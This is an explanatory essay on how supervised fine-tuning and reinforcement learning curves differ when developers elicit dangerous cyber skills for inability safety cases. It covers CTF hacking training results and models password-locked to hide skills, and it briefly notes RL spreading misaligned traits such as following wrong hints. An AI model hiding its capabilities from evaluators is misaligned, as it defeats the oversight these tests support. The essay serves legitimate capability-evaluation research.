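# How imitation and reinforcement learning differ as tests of whether an AI agent could learn dangerous skills

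## What is being plotted, and what is the plot meant to show?

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious damage, for instance by breaking into the computers that run a power grid. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring out its best performance. To find out which, testers often train the model further on that skill, which is called fine-tuning, and record how its score changes during the training. Any effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

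The two main kinds of fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce demonstrations of the task. In RL, the model attempts the task, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. SFT and RL can give very differently shaped curves for the same model. The difference matters most where a curve stays flat, because a developer may take that as a sign that the model can't learn the skill.

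### The inability argument

Developers use such results in a safety case, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers in nuclear energy and aviation have long written safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that they are now part of the safety policies of leading AI developers. In the simplest version for an AI model, the inability argument, developers argue that the model is safe to release because it lacks the skill needed to cause a given harm. Goemans and colleagues word the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The argument therefore cannot rely on filters, monitoring or the model's good behaviour.

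*Safety Cases* (2024) lays out the argument step by step. A red team, people whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways someone could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the listed attacks. The remaining steps are that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning would have brought out the skill if the model had it, that the model will stay incapable as people modify it after release, and that the red team has not overlooked a route attackers would find.

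The premise about later modification matters a great deal when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. In the threat model of *A Few Steps Further* (2026), whoever holds the weights chooses the data, the training method and the number of updates. Once copies circulate, the developer cannot take the model back. Tests of the released version alone are then a poor guide to its risks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier open releases in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They work at OpenAI and fine-tuned the company's own open model, gpt-oss, for hacking and biology before its release, as an attacker might do afterwards. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at most several million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

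### Willingness and ability

Fine-tuning can change both whether a model complies with a request and whether it succeeds. Wallace and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of training, one to stop refusals and one to build skill in a domain. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and during fine-tuning its score passed that of human experts. Part of that rise came from ending refusals, but the curve alone doesn't show how much. On OpenAI's hacking tests, the original model never refused, so refusals can't explain a low score there. An inability argument depends only on what the model is able to do, so an evaluator has to remove refusals before plotting ability.

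A model may also comply and still perform below its ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of SFT and RL on models they had trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. SFT on a few good demonstrations often recovered the skill, and RL often did so when testers could only score answers. Whether fine-tuning uncovers an old skill or teaches a new one doesn't matter for an inability argument, because an outsider with the weights can use the skill either way.

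### One task, two ways to train

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a model gets a text terminal and is told to find a string of random characters hidden on a practice computer, for example inside a locked archive. Evaluators like these tasks because success is easy to check. They are also agentic tasks, meaning that the model acts over many turns, typing a command, reading what the computer returns and deciding what to type next. The archive example might take five steps: listing the folders, noticing the archive, finding the password in a note elsewhere, opening the archive and reporting the string. The number of steps an agent must get right is the task length. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the chance that a single rollout succeeds before any fine-tuning is the initial success rate, p0.

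For SFT, the developer collects transcripts of successful solutions and trains the model to predict them token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The model need not have ever solved the task itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this training as minimising the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to demonstration y given task x.

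In RL, the model learns from its own attempts rather than from supplied solutions. It produces rollouts, a checker gives each a reward r(x, y), and training raises the average reward. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same task. Each rollout's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in sixteen finds the string, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so training makes the successful commands more likely. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

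The reward in this example is sparse because the model gets 1 for the right string and 0 for anything else, however close it came. A dense reward would also credit partial progress, such as finding the archive. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds. They rewarded the model on mathematics problems only for a correct final answer, but on programming problems they gave credit for the share of ten tests that the code passed. Developers often give a model a warm start by running SFT before RL, so that some early rollouts succeed.

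### What goes on the axes

The vertical axis shows success on held-out tasks, which the model has not seen in training. For example, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) held out 1,000 mathematics problems and gave the model 16 attempts at each after every 100 training steps. The usual score is pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. An attacker who can easily retry cares more about pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. For one task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that finds the string in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%.

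The choice between these scores can determine whether the same training run slopes up or down. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL on mathematics, its pass@1 on a set of 30 competition problems rose from 16% to 33%, while its pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%. The fall amounts to two problems, so it is weak evidence that the model lost any ability.

The horizontal axis shows effort, which developers may count in training steps, demonstrations, rollouts, computing time or money. Steps can mislead, because a step is one update of the model and takes very different amounts of work in SFT and RL. Cheng and colleagues trained the same base model both ways. One SFT step used 512 ready-made demonstrations. One RL step used 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the model had to write 8,192 texts before each update. The SFT run lasted 117 steps and the RL run 200,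 so the two look like similar efforts on an axis of steps, but SFT used about 60,000 texts and RL about 1.6 million.

That count makes SFT look better than it should, because it leaves out the cost of having a larger model write the 40,000 demonstrations. For an unusual hacking skill, a human expert may have to write them, and the two methods could then rank differently if the axis showed money spent.

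Rollouts usually take up most of the time in RL. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70% to over 90% of each step's time. Its own measurements are lower, at 49% for fairly short responses and 58% for longer reasoning. For an agent learning software tasks, *PEARL* (2026) reports 81.8% of total running time, even with four times as many processors on rollouts as on training. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that generation time for a small model grew roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts, so that number is a fair stand-in for compute as long as rollout length stays about the same. But length often changes, and Cheng and colleagues saw rollouts lengthen during training, so later steps took more compute. The same scores then look flatter towards the right when plotted against processor-hours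 than against steps.

The choice of horizontal axis can change the comparison even between two RL methods. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares an existing method, DAPO, with its own method, POPO, on an arithmetic puzzle. DAPO discards groups of rollouts that all got the same reward and generates more until the batch is full. POPO fills the gaps with recent groups that had mixed results. Plotted against training steps, the two perform about equally well, and they finish at 61.5% and 60.4%. But DAPO needed about four times as many rollouts (877,000 to POPO's 205,000) and not quite twice as much time (5.6 hours to 3.2).

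A logarithmic axis, on which each equal distance multiplies the effort by ten, alters the shape most of all. Khatri and colleagues fit their RL results with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is compute, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. Take B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 processor-hours. The model has then made 1% of its gain after 10 hours, 9% after 100, half after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. On a logarithmic axis this is an S, with a long flat start and a sudden climb. On an ordinary axis the same numbers rise fastest at the very beginning and have no flat start at all. Anyone looking for a plateau, a stretch of training in which the score hardly moves, or for the fast rise after it, known as takeoff, should check the scale first.

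### From a flat curve to a claim about other people

A developer who sees the curve level off would like to conclude that the model has reached saturation, meaning that more fine-tuning effort of a stated kind would not raise the score.

1. The score on held-out tasks stopped rising as the developer put in more effort.
2. The method was strong, so if the model could have done better, the training would have shown it. *(A plateau threatens this step.)*
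3. Other people who fine-tune the model with similar effort will therefore do little better.

Goemans and colleagues use a similar inference in their template. They say evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and "the efforts begin to yield diminishing returns". They also note that the inference can fail if the demonstrations don't suit the model, the training doesn't converge, or a state has better data than the developer.

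A curve approaching a ceiling can look just like one that has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted two formulas, one with a ceiling and one that rises forever, to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and over that range the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, one run stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling and the other levelled off.

The assumption that the method was strong is harder to defend. Khatri and colleagues found that different RL methods have different performance ceilings on the same model and data. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer without that fix would have seen the score level off near 0.52, even though an outsider with it could have gone well past that. In 2024, *Safety Cases* called SFT the "gold standard" for inability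 arguments and gave failed RL less weight as evidence of inability, arguing that RL reinforces whatever earns reward without directly encouraging the model to explore intelligently. OpenAI nonetheless relied mainly on RL for gpt-oss a year later, so how much weight to give a failed RL run is now a practical question.

The hidden string shows how little such a run may reveal. Suppose that p0 is one in a million and the developer spends 1.6 million rollouts, as many as Cheng and colleagues used in their RL run. The model would find the string once or twice, probably too seldom to learn from. A model that could never find it would produce almost the same line along the bottom of the plot. But an outsider who first trained the model on a few dozen demonstrations would start RL with a higher p0.

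## How does a model's score rise when it imitates demonstrations?

Demonstrations can help a model that almost never succeeds, because SFT doesn't depend on the model's own successes. Scores usually rise early, then less with each further demonstration. On long tasks, though, a score that counts only completed tasks can hide the early learning.

### A signal from every token

The probability π(y | x) of a whole demonstration is a product of token probabilities, so the SFT loss splits into a sum with one term for each token:

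−log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the next token of the demonstration, given everything before it. A token with a 90% chance adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with a 1% chance adds 4.6. If the model assigns probability p to the correct token, training raises that token's internal score in proportion to 1 − p, so the least likely tokens get the largest corrections.

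Suppose that only one sequence of five commands finds the hidden string in the practice computer's locked archive. A model that gives each command a 6.3% chance succeeds in about one rollout in a million. In RL with a sparse reward, it would have to produce all five in a row before it could learn anything. A single demonstration gives a correction for each of the five. If training doubles the chance of every command, the initial success rate p0 rises 32-fold, to about one in 31,000. Almost any test would still show a score of zero, even though the model has learned a lot.

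Jiang and colleagues make the contrast between SFT and RL precise by writing SFT as a special case of RL. Only a rollout that matches the demonstration gets a reward, and the reward is 1/π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the model's probability of producing that demonstration. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the solution, the reward would be a million, which offsets how rarely the model would produce it.

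The transcript of an agentic task also contains the computer's replies. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained models to fix bugs in software projects, left those replies out of the loss so that the models learned to reason and act rather than to predict program output.

### Steady learning can look like a late rise

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and a single error ruins the attempt. The chance of finishing the task is then q²⁰, compared with q⁵ for a five-step task.

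| Chance of getting a step right (q) | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |

An evaluator who gave the model one attempt at each of 100 such 20-step tasks would almost certainly see no successes at q = 0.6 and about one at q = 0.8. That is the largest improvement in the table, but the plot would show a plateau. Going from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.001 percentage points to the final score, while going from 0.95 to 0.96 adds about 8. A model that improves at a constant pace on each step can therefore have a final score that stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises sharply, under SFT as well as RL.

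In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others, and agents often recover from errors. Most benchmarks also mix short and long tasks. Agents start to succeed at the short ones first, so the average score rises more smoothly than the score on any one long task.

The loss on held-out demonstrations can reveal learning that the final score misses. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used this loss to compare training sets for a 7-billion-parameter coding model, because models of that size solve almost nothing on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. In a small check, the versions of the model with lower loss also wrote first actions that overlapped more with the demonstrated ones. Han regards this as limited support for the measure. The loss also can't show how well an agent carries on from its own earlier steps, because it is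 calculated for each token as if the teacher had taken all the steps before it.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar places

An agent looking for the archive might mistype a folder name and get an error message. If the teacher never mistyped anything, no demonstration shows what to do next, and the agent becomes more likely to make another mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how errors compound when one mistake leads the learner into situations the demonstrations never covered.

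*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting shortfall can grow with the square of task length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple derivation, which assumes that the learner errs with probability ε at each step of an H-step task and loses all the remaining steps after its first error.

1. The first error comes at step t with chance ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹.
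2. It costs the learner that step and every later one, H − t + 1 in all.
3. Adding up chance times cost over all steps gives a loss of at most about εH², and never more than H.

With a 1% error rate, the learner loses an average of about 2 steps in a 20-step task and about 7 in a 40-step task, so doubling the task length more than triples the loss.

The square appears because this calculation gives credit for every step. A CTF task gives credit only at the end, so an early error loses no more credit than a late one. The chance of failure is then at most εH, which grows in proportion to the number of steps. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of failure is 18% for 20 steps and 33% for 40.

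One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert say what to do in the situations it reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* introduced a method of this kind, DAgger, and proved that the learner's errors grow only linearly with task length. But the expert must be available throughout training, which is expensive for a rare hacking skill.

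Ordinary imitation may not need the remedy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revisited the problem using the logarithmic loss, the same loss as in SFT, where the classical analysis had counted wrong actions. They considered an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

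8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R the largest total reward a rollout can earn, and |Π| the number of strategies the learner can choose from. Task length doesn't appear in the formula. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, R is 1 however long the task is.

The proof uses the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the rollout, instead of adding up a separate risk for each step. If steps fail independently, the per-step success rate q must be higher on longer tasks to give the same chance of success. For example, q = 0.95 over 20 steps and q = 0.975 over 40 steps both give about 36% success.

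The result depends on conditions that a hacking task may not meet. The learner must be able to represent the expert's strategy, and the set of strategies it chooses from must not grow with task length. Using the same parameters at every step, as language models do, helps with the second condition. Experts whose actions vary are also harder to imitate. For them, the upper bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

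Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks whose length they could vary. Error did not grow noticeably with length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did when a language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complex expert. Long hacking tasks are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a longer attack often needs additional skills, not just more repetitions of the same ones.

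### Curves from hacking exercises

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, tested the effect of training on a few hundred demonstrations. They set up 658 CTF challenges on isolated practice computers and had two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt them. They kept only attempts that found the hidden string, with at most two per challenge, which left 486 demonstrations from 274 challenges. Then they fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on these demonstrations and tested them on 323 other challenges. Training made two passes through the data in batches of 16, which took only about 60 updates.

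The same group had earlier tried a much larger set of demonstrations, made without practice computers. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 write-ups in which human competitors explained their solutions. One model played the competitor, and another simulated the computer, using the write-up to invent plausible replies and sometimes give a hint. This produced 9,464 demonstrations of usable length. Both studies report pass@1 on the same test challenges.

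| Qwen3 model | Before training | After 486 CTF-Dojo demonstrations | After 9,464 Cyber-Zero demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The largest CTF-Dojo gain, 9.9 points, amounts to solving 32 more of the 323 challenges. Half of those 32 came from a set of 91 high-school-level challenges. The 32-billion-parameter model still failed about 90% of the university-level challenges.

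In the CTF-Dojo study, Zhuo and colleagues also trained on smaller subsets of the demonstrations. The largest model's score rose almost in a straight line, by about two points per hundred demonstrations, and was still rising with the full set. That pace can't continue for long, since the model would solve every challenge before it had seen 4,000 demonstrations. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 20.1% before this training and 19.8% after 100 demonstrations, but that difference is a single challenge, so it isn't evidence of a plateau.

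The largest model scored only 1.5 points higher with Cyber-Zero's demonstrations, although there were nearly twenty times as many. This comparison can't establish diminishing returns, because Cyber-Zero's demonstrations came from simulated computers and the smaller set's came from real ones. The smaller models gained 3 to 4 points from the larger set.

In the Cyber-Zero data, adding new challenges and adding new solutions to existing challenges both raised the model's scores. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on only a tenth of the challenges, it scored 58.2% on the high-school set, slightly below the 60.4% it scored before training on the demonstrations. When they used all the challenges, it scored 73.6%. Raising the number of demonstrations per challenge from one to three increased its score on the university-level set from 5.7% to 9.9%.

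Cyber-Zero also reports gains from a starting score of zero. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved none of 40 professional-level challenges before training and three afterwards. A model of the same size that other researchers had specialised for software engineering rose from zero on all three test sets to an average of 16.7%. But it had been failing to follow basic instructions before the training, and the same training took the ordinary Qwen2.5 model from 10.8% to 16.8%. Much of the specialised model's gain therefore probably came from recovering skill it already had.

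### What the demonstrations leave out

SFT can teach only what someone has demonstrated, and automatic collection yields the fewest demonstrations where the teachers are weakest. The two CTF-Dojo teachers solved 141 of 228 cryptography challenges but only 20 of 163 in binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs). Both CTF studies also dropped demonstrations longer than 32,768 tokens to save computing power, which removed the longest solutions. If an SFT curve levels off on long or unusual tasks, the cause may be gaps in the data. An outsider who pays human experts to write the missing demonstrations could then get further.

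A student model can outscore the teachers it imitates. In the CTF-Dojo study, the best student scored 31.9% on the test challenges, while its teachers, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, scored 30.3% and 24.5%. One likely reason is that the student saw only the teachers' successes, from up to six attempts each. The teachers also had human write-ups as hints, which raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate on the training challenges from 23.9% to 32.5%. The researchers removed the hints before training the students. Using both teachers worked better than using either alone, though the combined set of demonstrations was also larger.

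A successful rollout can still be a poor demonstration. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that the CTF-Dojo filter checks only whether a rollout found the hidden string, not how. Rollouts that succeed through a lucky guess or after a long detour therefore pass, and SFT trains the student to reproduce them. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) claims that the weakest step limits a demonstration's value. That is probably too strong for detours that include a recovery, because they show the student how to correct a mistake. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a student learned more from teachers that explored and recovered by themselves than from teachers that worked from a known solution.

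Choosing better problems can raise a model's score as much as adding more. *SWE-Master* compared training on a random sample of successful demonstrations with training on a sample that left out problems the teachers solved every time. The model scored 57.8% with the selected sample and 54.2% with the random one. An evaluator who had plotted only the random sample's results would have underestimated the limit of imitation by 3.6 points.

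### From hundreds of demonstrations to tens of thousands

Training on very few demonstrations can lower a model's score. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to repair security flaws in real C and C++ programs. Before this training, the model repaired 8.7% of the test cases. It repaired 3.6% after 220 demonstrations, 12.1% after 440 and 16.0% after 880, with no sign of levelling off. The initial drop is much larger than the dip of one or two challenges in the CTF scores. Each version made three passes through its data, so the one trained on the smallest set also received the fewest updates, and too little training may partly explain its low score.

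Training improved the two models in different ways. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter model kept editing code without testing it, and it tested a repair after making it on only 20.7% of tasks. Training raised that share to 82.7%. Its success rate on the tasks where it did test hardly changed, so it had learned to work in a sensible order rather than to write better repairs. The 31-billion-parameter model already tested its work 92.7% of the time. Its score rose from 58.0% to 72.7%, close to its teacher's 74.0%, mainly because it wrote better repairs. On a second benchmark, in programming languages absent from the training data, it scored 14.8% and its teacher scored 13.0%.

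The early rise in an SFT curve can therefore come from both learning how to approach the task and getting better at its hard parts. Both count against an inability argument, but they affect forecasts of the rest of the curve differently. Once a model tests its work every time, that habit can't raise its score any further, and more progress has to come from getting better at the hard parts.

Over larger ranges, software studies have found that scores grow roughly logarithmically, with each doubling of the data adding a similar number of points. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports this pattern for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, with no leveling off in the range tested. *SWE-Master* used up to about 60,000 demonstrations, and its 32-billion-parameter model rose from 6.2% to 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that people have checked for solvability.

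*SWE-Master* reports that the model's score curve began to flatten beyond 48,000 demonstrations and describes this as a possible saturation point. The evidence for saturation is thin, because going from 48,000 to 60,000 demonstrations adds only a quarter more data, about a third of a doubling. Even a logarithmic curve with no ceiling would rise little over that range. The model could also still improve by other means, since continuing with RL from the same point raised its score from 57.8% to 61.4%.

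## Why can reinforcement learning show nothing for a long time and then rise quickly?

*SWE-Master*'s RL stage started from a model that already fixed more than half of the bugs in its test. RL with a pass/fail reward learns from the difference between successes and failures, so a model that almost never succeeds has much less to learn from, and its score can stay near zero for most of a run. But each success makes the next one more likely, so once the score starts to rise, it can reach a high level in a small fraction of the time it spent near zero.

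### One update with a pass/fail reward

Most RL methods for language models are policy-gradient methods. The policy is the model's rule for choosing actions, and the gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, works as follows.

1. The model produces a rollout y for task x by sampling from its own probabilities, π(y | x).
2. A checker gives the rollout a reward r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
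3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b, usually the average reward, to get the advantage r − b.
4. It changes the parameters by η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x), where η is the learning rate.

The last factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction that raises the log-probability of that rollout fastest. SFT moves the parameters in the same direction for a demonstration. RL with a pass/fail reward is therefore a kind of imitation too, in which the model imitates its own successes. Averaged over everything the model might produce, the update is

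η · p · (average of ∇ log π(y | x) over successful rollouts),

where p is the current chance of success. The factor p causes the plateau. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the average RL update is 10,000 times smaller than an SFT update on those same successes would be. When Jiang and colleagues wrote SFT as RL with a reward of 1/π(y | x), that enormous reward was what cancelled this factor.

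GRPO estimates this average from small groups of rollouts, and a group in which all of them fail contributes nothing. With 16 rollouts and a success chance of 1 in 10,000, the share of groups that contain a success is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁶ ≈ 0.16%,

or about one group in 625. An agent would be in this position on a 20-step task if it got each step right 63% of the time and could not recover from errors. Someone watching it work would probably not call it hopeless.

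Cheng and colleagues used 512 groups of 16 rollouts in each RL step. If every task in such a batch had a success chance of 1 in 10,000, 44% of the steps would contain no success. DAPO discards groups that provide no training signal and samples more until the batch is full, so every update has something to learn from. At this success rate, however, filling one batch with 512 useful groups would take about five million rollouts, three times as many as Cheng and colleagues used in their whole run. The plateau would therefore look short when plotted against training steps, even though it would still appear when plotted against rollouts.

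A dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, can avoid the problem. On the 20-step task, a rollout that fails after nine steps would earn more than one that fails after two, so nearly every group would have non-zero advantages. Someone has to decide what earns partial credit, though, and in a real attack it may be hard to tell which early steps contribute to success.

### The wait in a model with one parameter

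A very simple model is enough to show how the waiting time depends on the initial success rate p0. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the chance of success through the logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

As θ rises, p climbs from near 0 to near 1, and its slope dp/dθ is p(1 − p). Both methods push θ uphill, but on different quantities. SFT raises log p, which has slope 1 − p. Policy gradient raises p itself, which has slope p(1 − p). Multiplying each push by dp/dθ gives the speed at which the success rate changes:

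- SFT: dp/dt = p(1 − p)²
- Policy gradient: dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

The time needed to reach a 50% success rate is the integral of 1/(dp/dt) from p0 to one half. The exact results are

- SFT: ln((1 − p0)/p0) + 2 − 1/(1 − p0), or about ln(1/p0) + 1
- Policy gradient: 1/p0 + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0) − 1/(1 − p0), or about 1/p0 + 2 ln(1/p0)

| Initial success rate (p0) | Time to 50% with SFT | Time to 50% with policy gradient |
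|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.01% | 10.2 | 10,017 |

Making success a hundred times rarer roughly doubles the time for SFT but multiplies the time for policy gradient by more than ninety. The table doesn't show that SFT is a thousand times faster, because the two columns' time units aren't comparable. A unit of SFT and a unit of RL involve different amounts of work, and developers choose different learning rates for them.

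The policy-gradient curve is easier to picture through 1/p, the average number of attempts per success. While p is small, 1/p falls by about one per unit of time. A model that starts at one success in 10,000 attempts needs about 5,000 units to reach one in 5,000, and about 9,000 to reach one in 1,000. By then 90% of the wait is over, but a test of 100 attempts would still most likely produce no successes. The rise from 5% to 95% then takes only about 50 units, or half a percent of the whole run.

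With SFT, the same model takes about 6 units to go from 0.01% to 5%, 4 more to reach 50%, and another 21 to reach 95%, so most of the time goes into the slow rise at the end. This fits the usual description of SFT curves as rising early and then flattening, whereas nearly all of the flat part of the policy-gradient curve comes at the beginning.

Longer tasks widen the gap. If an agent gets each of L steps right with probability q, then p0 is q^L, so ln(1/p0) grows in proportion to L while 1/p0 grows exponentially. At 63% per step, going from 20 steps to 40 doubles ln(1/p0) from about 9 to about 18, but raises 1/p0 from about 10,000 to about 100 million.

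Real networks have billions of parameters, and training on one task changes the chance of success on others. The one-parameter model leaves out these effects between tasks and the randomness of sampling. It describes a single isolated task on which the algorithm knows the average update exactly.

### What GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes

In a very large group with pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is a small number when successes are rare, so dividing each advantage by it makes the update larger. The success rate then changes at a speed of (p(1 − p))^(3/2), and the time to 50% becomes

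2(1 − 2p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)), or about 2/√p0.

Lowering p0 from 1% to 0.01% now raises the wait about tenfold, from about 20 units to about 200, compared with more than ninetyfold under plain policy gradient.

But the formula assumes that the group contains many successes, which at p0 = 0.01% would take far more than 10,000 rollouts of a single task. In a group of 16, the standard deviation is zero if all rollouts fail and at least 0.24 otherwise, so the advantage of a lone success is at most √15, or about 3.9, however rare success is. When successes are rarer than one per group, the share of groups with a success is proportional to p. The average update is then about 3.9p, and the wait is again proportional to 1/p0. For p0 = 0.01%, it is roughly 2,600 units.

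Making the groups somewhat larger doesn't solve this. In the same range, the largest possible advantage grows with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size roughly halves the number of updates. But each update then needs four times as many rollouts, so the total number of rollouts roughly doubles.

Luck also affects when the rise begins. With p0 at 1 in 10,000, the first success comes after 10,000 rollouts on average, but 37% of runs would have none by then, and 5% would have none after 30,000. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows how much early samples can affect later training. Its simulations use RLOO, which matches GRPO without the division by the standard deviation if the model is updated once per batch. In twenty runs that began from the same point, with two equally good and equally likely actions, the action that came to dominate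 depended on which one the algorithm happened to sample early. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced the differences between runs. A developer who runs RL once on a very hard task therefore sees only one of a wide range of possible curves.

### When the average update itself is tiny

It would be natural to blame the plateau on sampling alone and expect more rollouts per update to fix it. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the difficulty goes deeper. Their theorem concerns the exact average gradient, which an algorithm could compute only with unlimited rollouts. For an input x, its size is at most

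6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how strongly the network's raw scores respond to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible outputs. If nearly all outputs earn the same reward, σ is close to zero, and so is the gradient. It makes no difference whether that shared reward is good or bad.

With a pass/fail reward, σ is √(p(1 − p)). As the success rate drops from 50% to 0.01%, the factor σ^(2/3) falls from 0.63 to about 0.05. This factor only sets an upper limit on the gradient. In the one-parameter model, the gradient shrinks much faster, in proportion to p, but the theorem covers any network that turns scores into token probabilities in the standard way. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for PPO, another widely used RL method. SFT has no such limit, because its gradient need not vanish until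 the model is close to reproducing the demonstrations.

Common optimizers don't remove the obstacle either. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a task's tiny gradient stays tiny relative to those of the other tasks in the batch. Razin and colleagues used Adam in their experiments, and in three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark, many inputs still had poor rewards with almost no spread, and RL improved those rewards little. Raising the learning rate, making the outputs more random and rewarding variety did not help enough. The models were GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, so the experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it affects today's models.

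A short round of SFT before RL worked best. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the inputs let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. The one-parameter model gives one reason why a warm start doesn't have to teach the task well. In that model, SFT raises the success rate from 0.01% to 1% in under 5 units of time, which saves policy gradient about 9,900 of the 10,017 units it would otherwise need.

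### How a rare strategy grows

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes RL with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a language model, the "population" is the set of outputs it might produce, and an update multiplies the probability of each output by its own factor ω. If each output's trait score s stays fixed, the average score changes by the covariance of ω and s.

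If the trait is success, with s equal to 1 or 0, the covariance works out as

change in p = p(1 − p) · (average ω of successes − average ω of failures).

Suppose an update doubles the probability of every successful rollout. A model with a 10% success rate gains 10 percentage points, while a model at 0.01% gains 0.01 points. The relative improvement is the same, but only the first gain would be visible on a plot.

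Soubki and colleagues checked the equation on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a group-relative method on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Their estimates closely tracked how the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed over 100 updates. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the model ended up following nearly every wrong hint in the test. In a separate simulation, a trait that no output showed could not change, even if it would have been correlated with higher reward. A language model gives almost any sequence of commands a probability above zero, so in practice a hacking technique that appears in no output is one too rare for the run to sample.

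Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several RL pipelines. The paper focuses on misaligned traits. A rare but effective way of breaking into a computer is also a trait in this sense, so one can likewise ask how often it appears and how much more reward it earns than what the model does otherwise.

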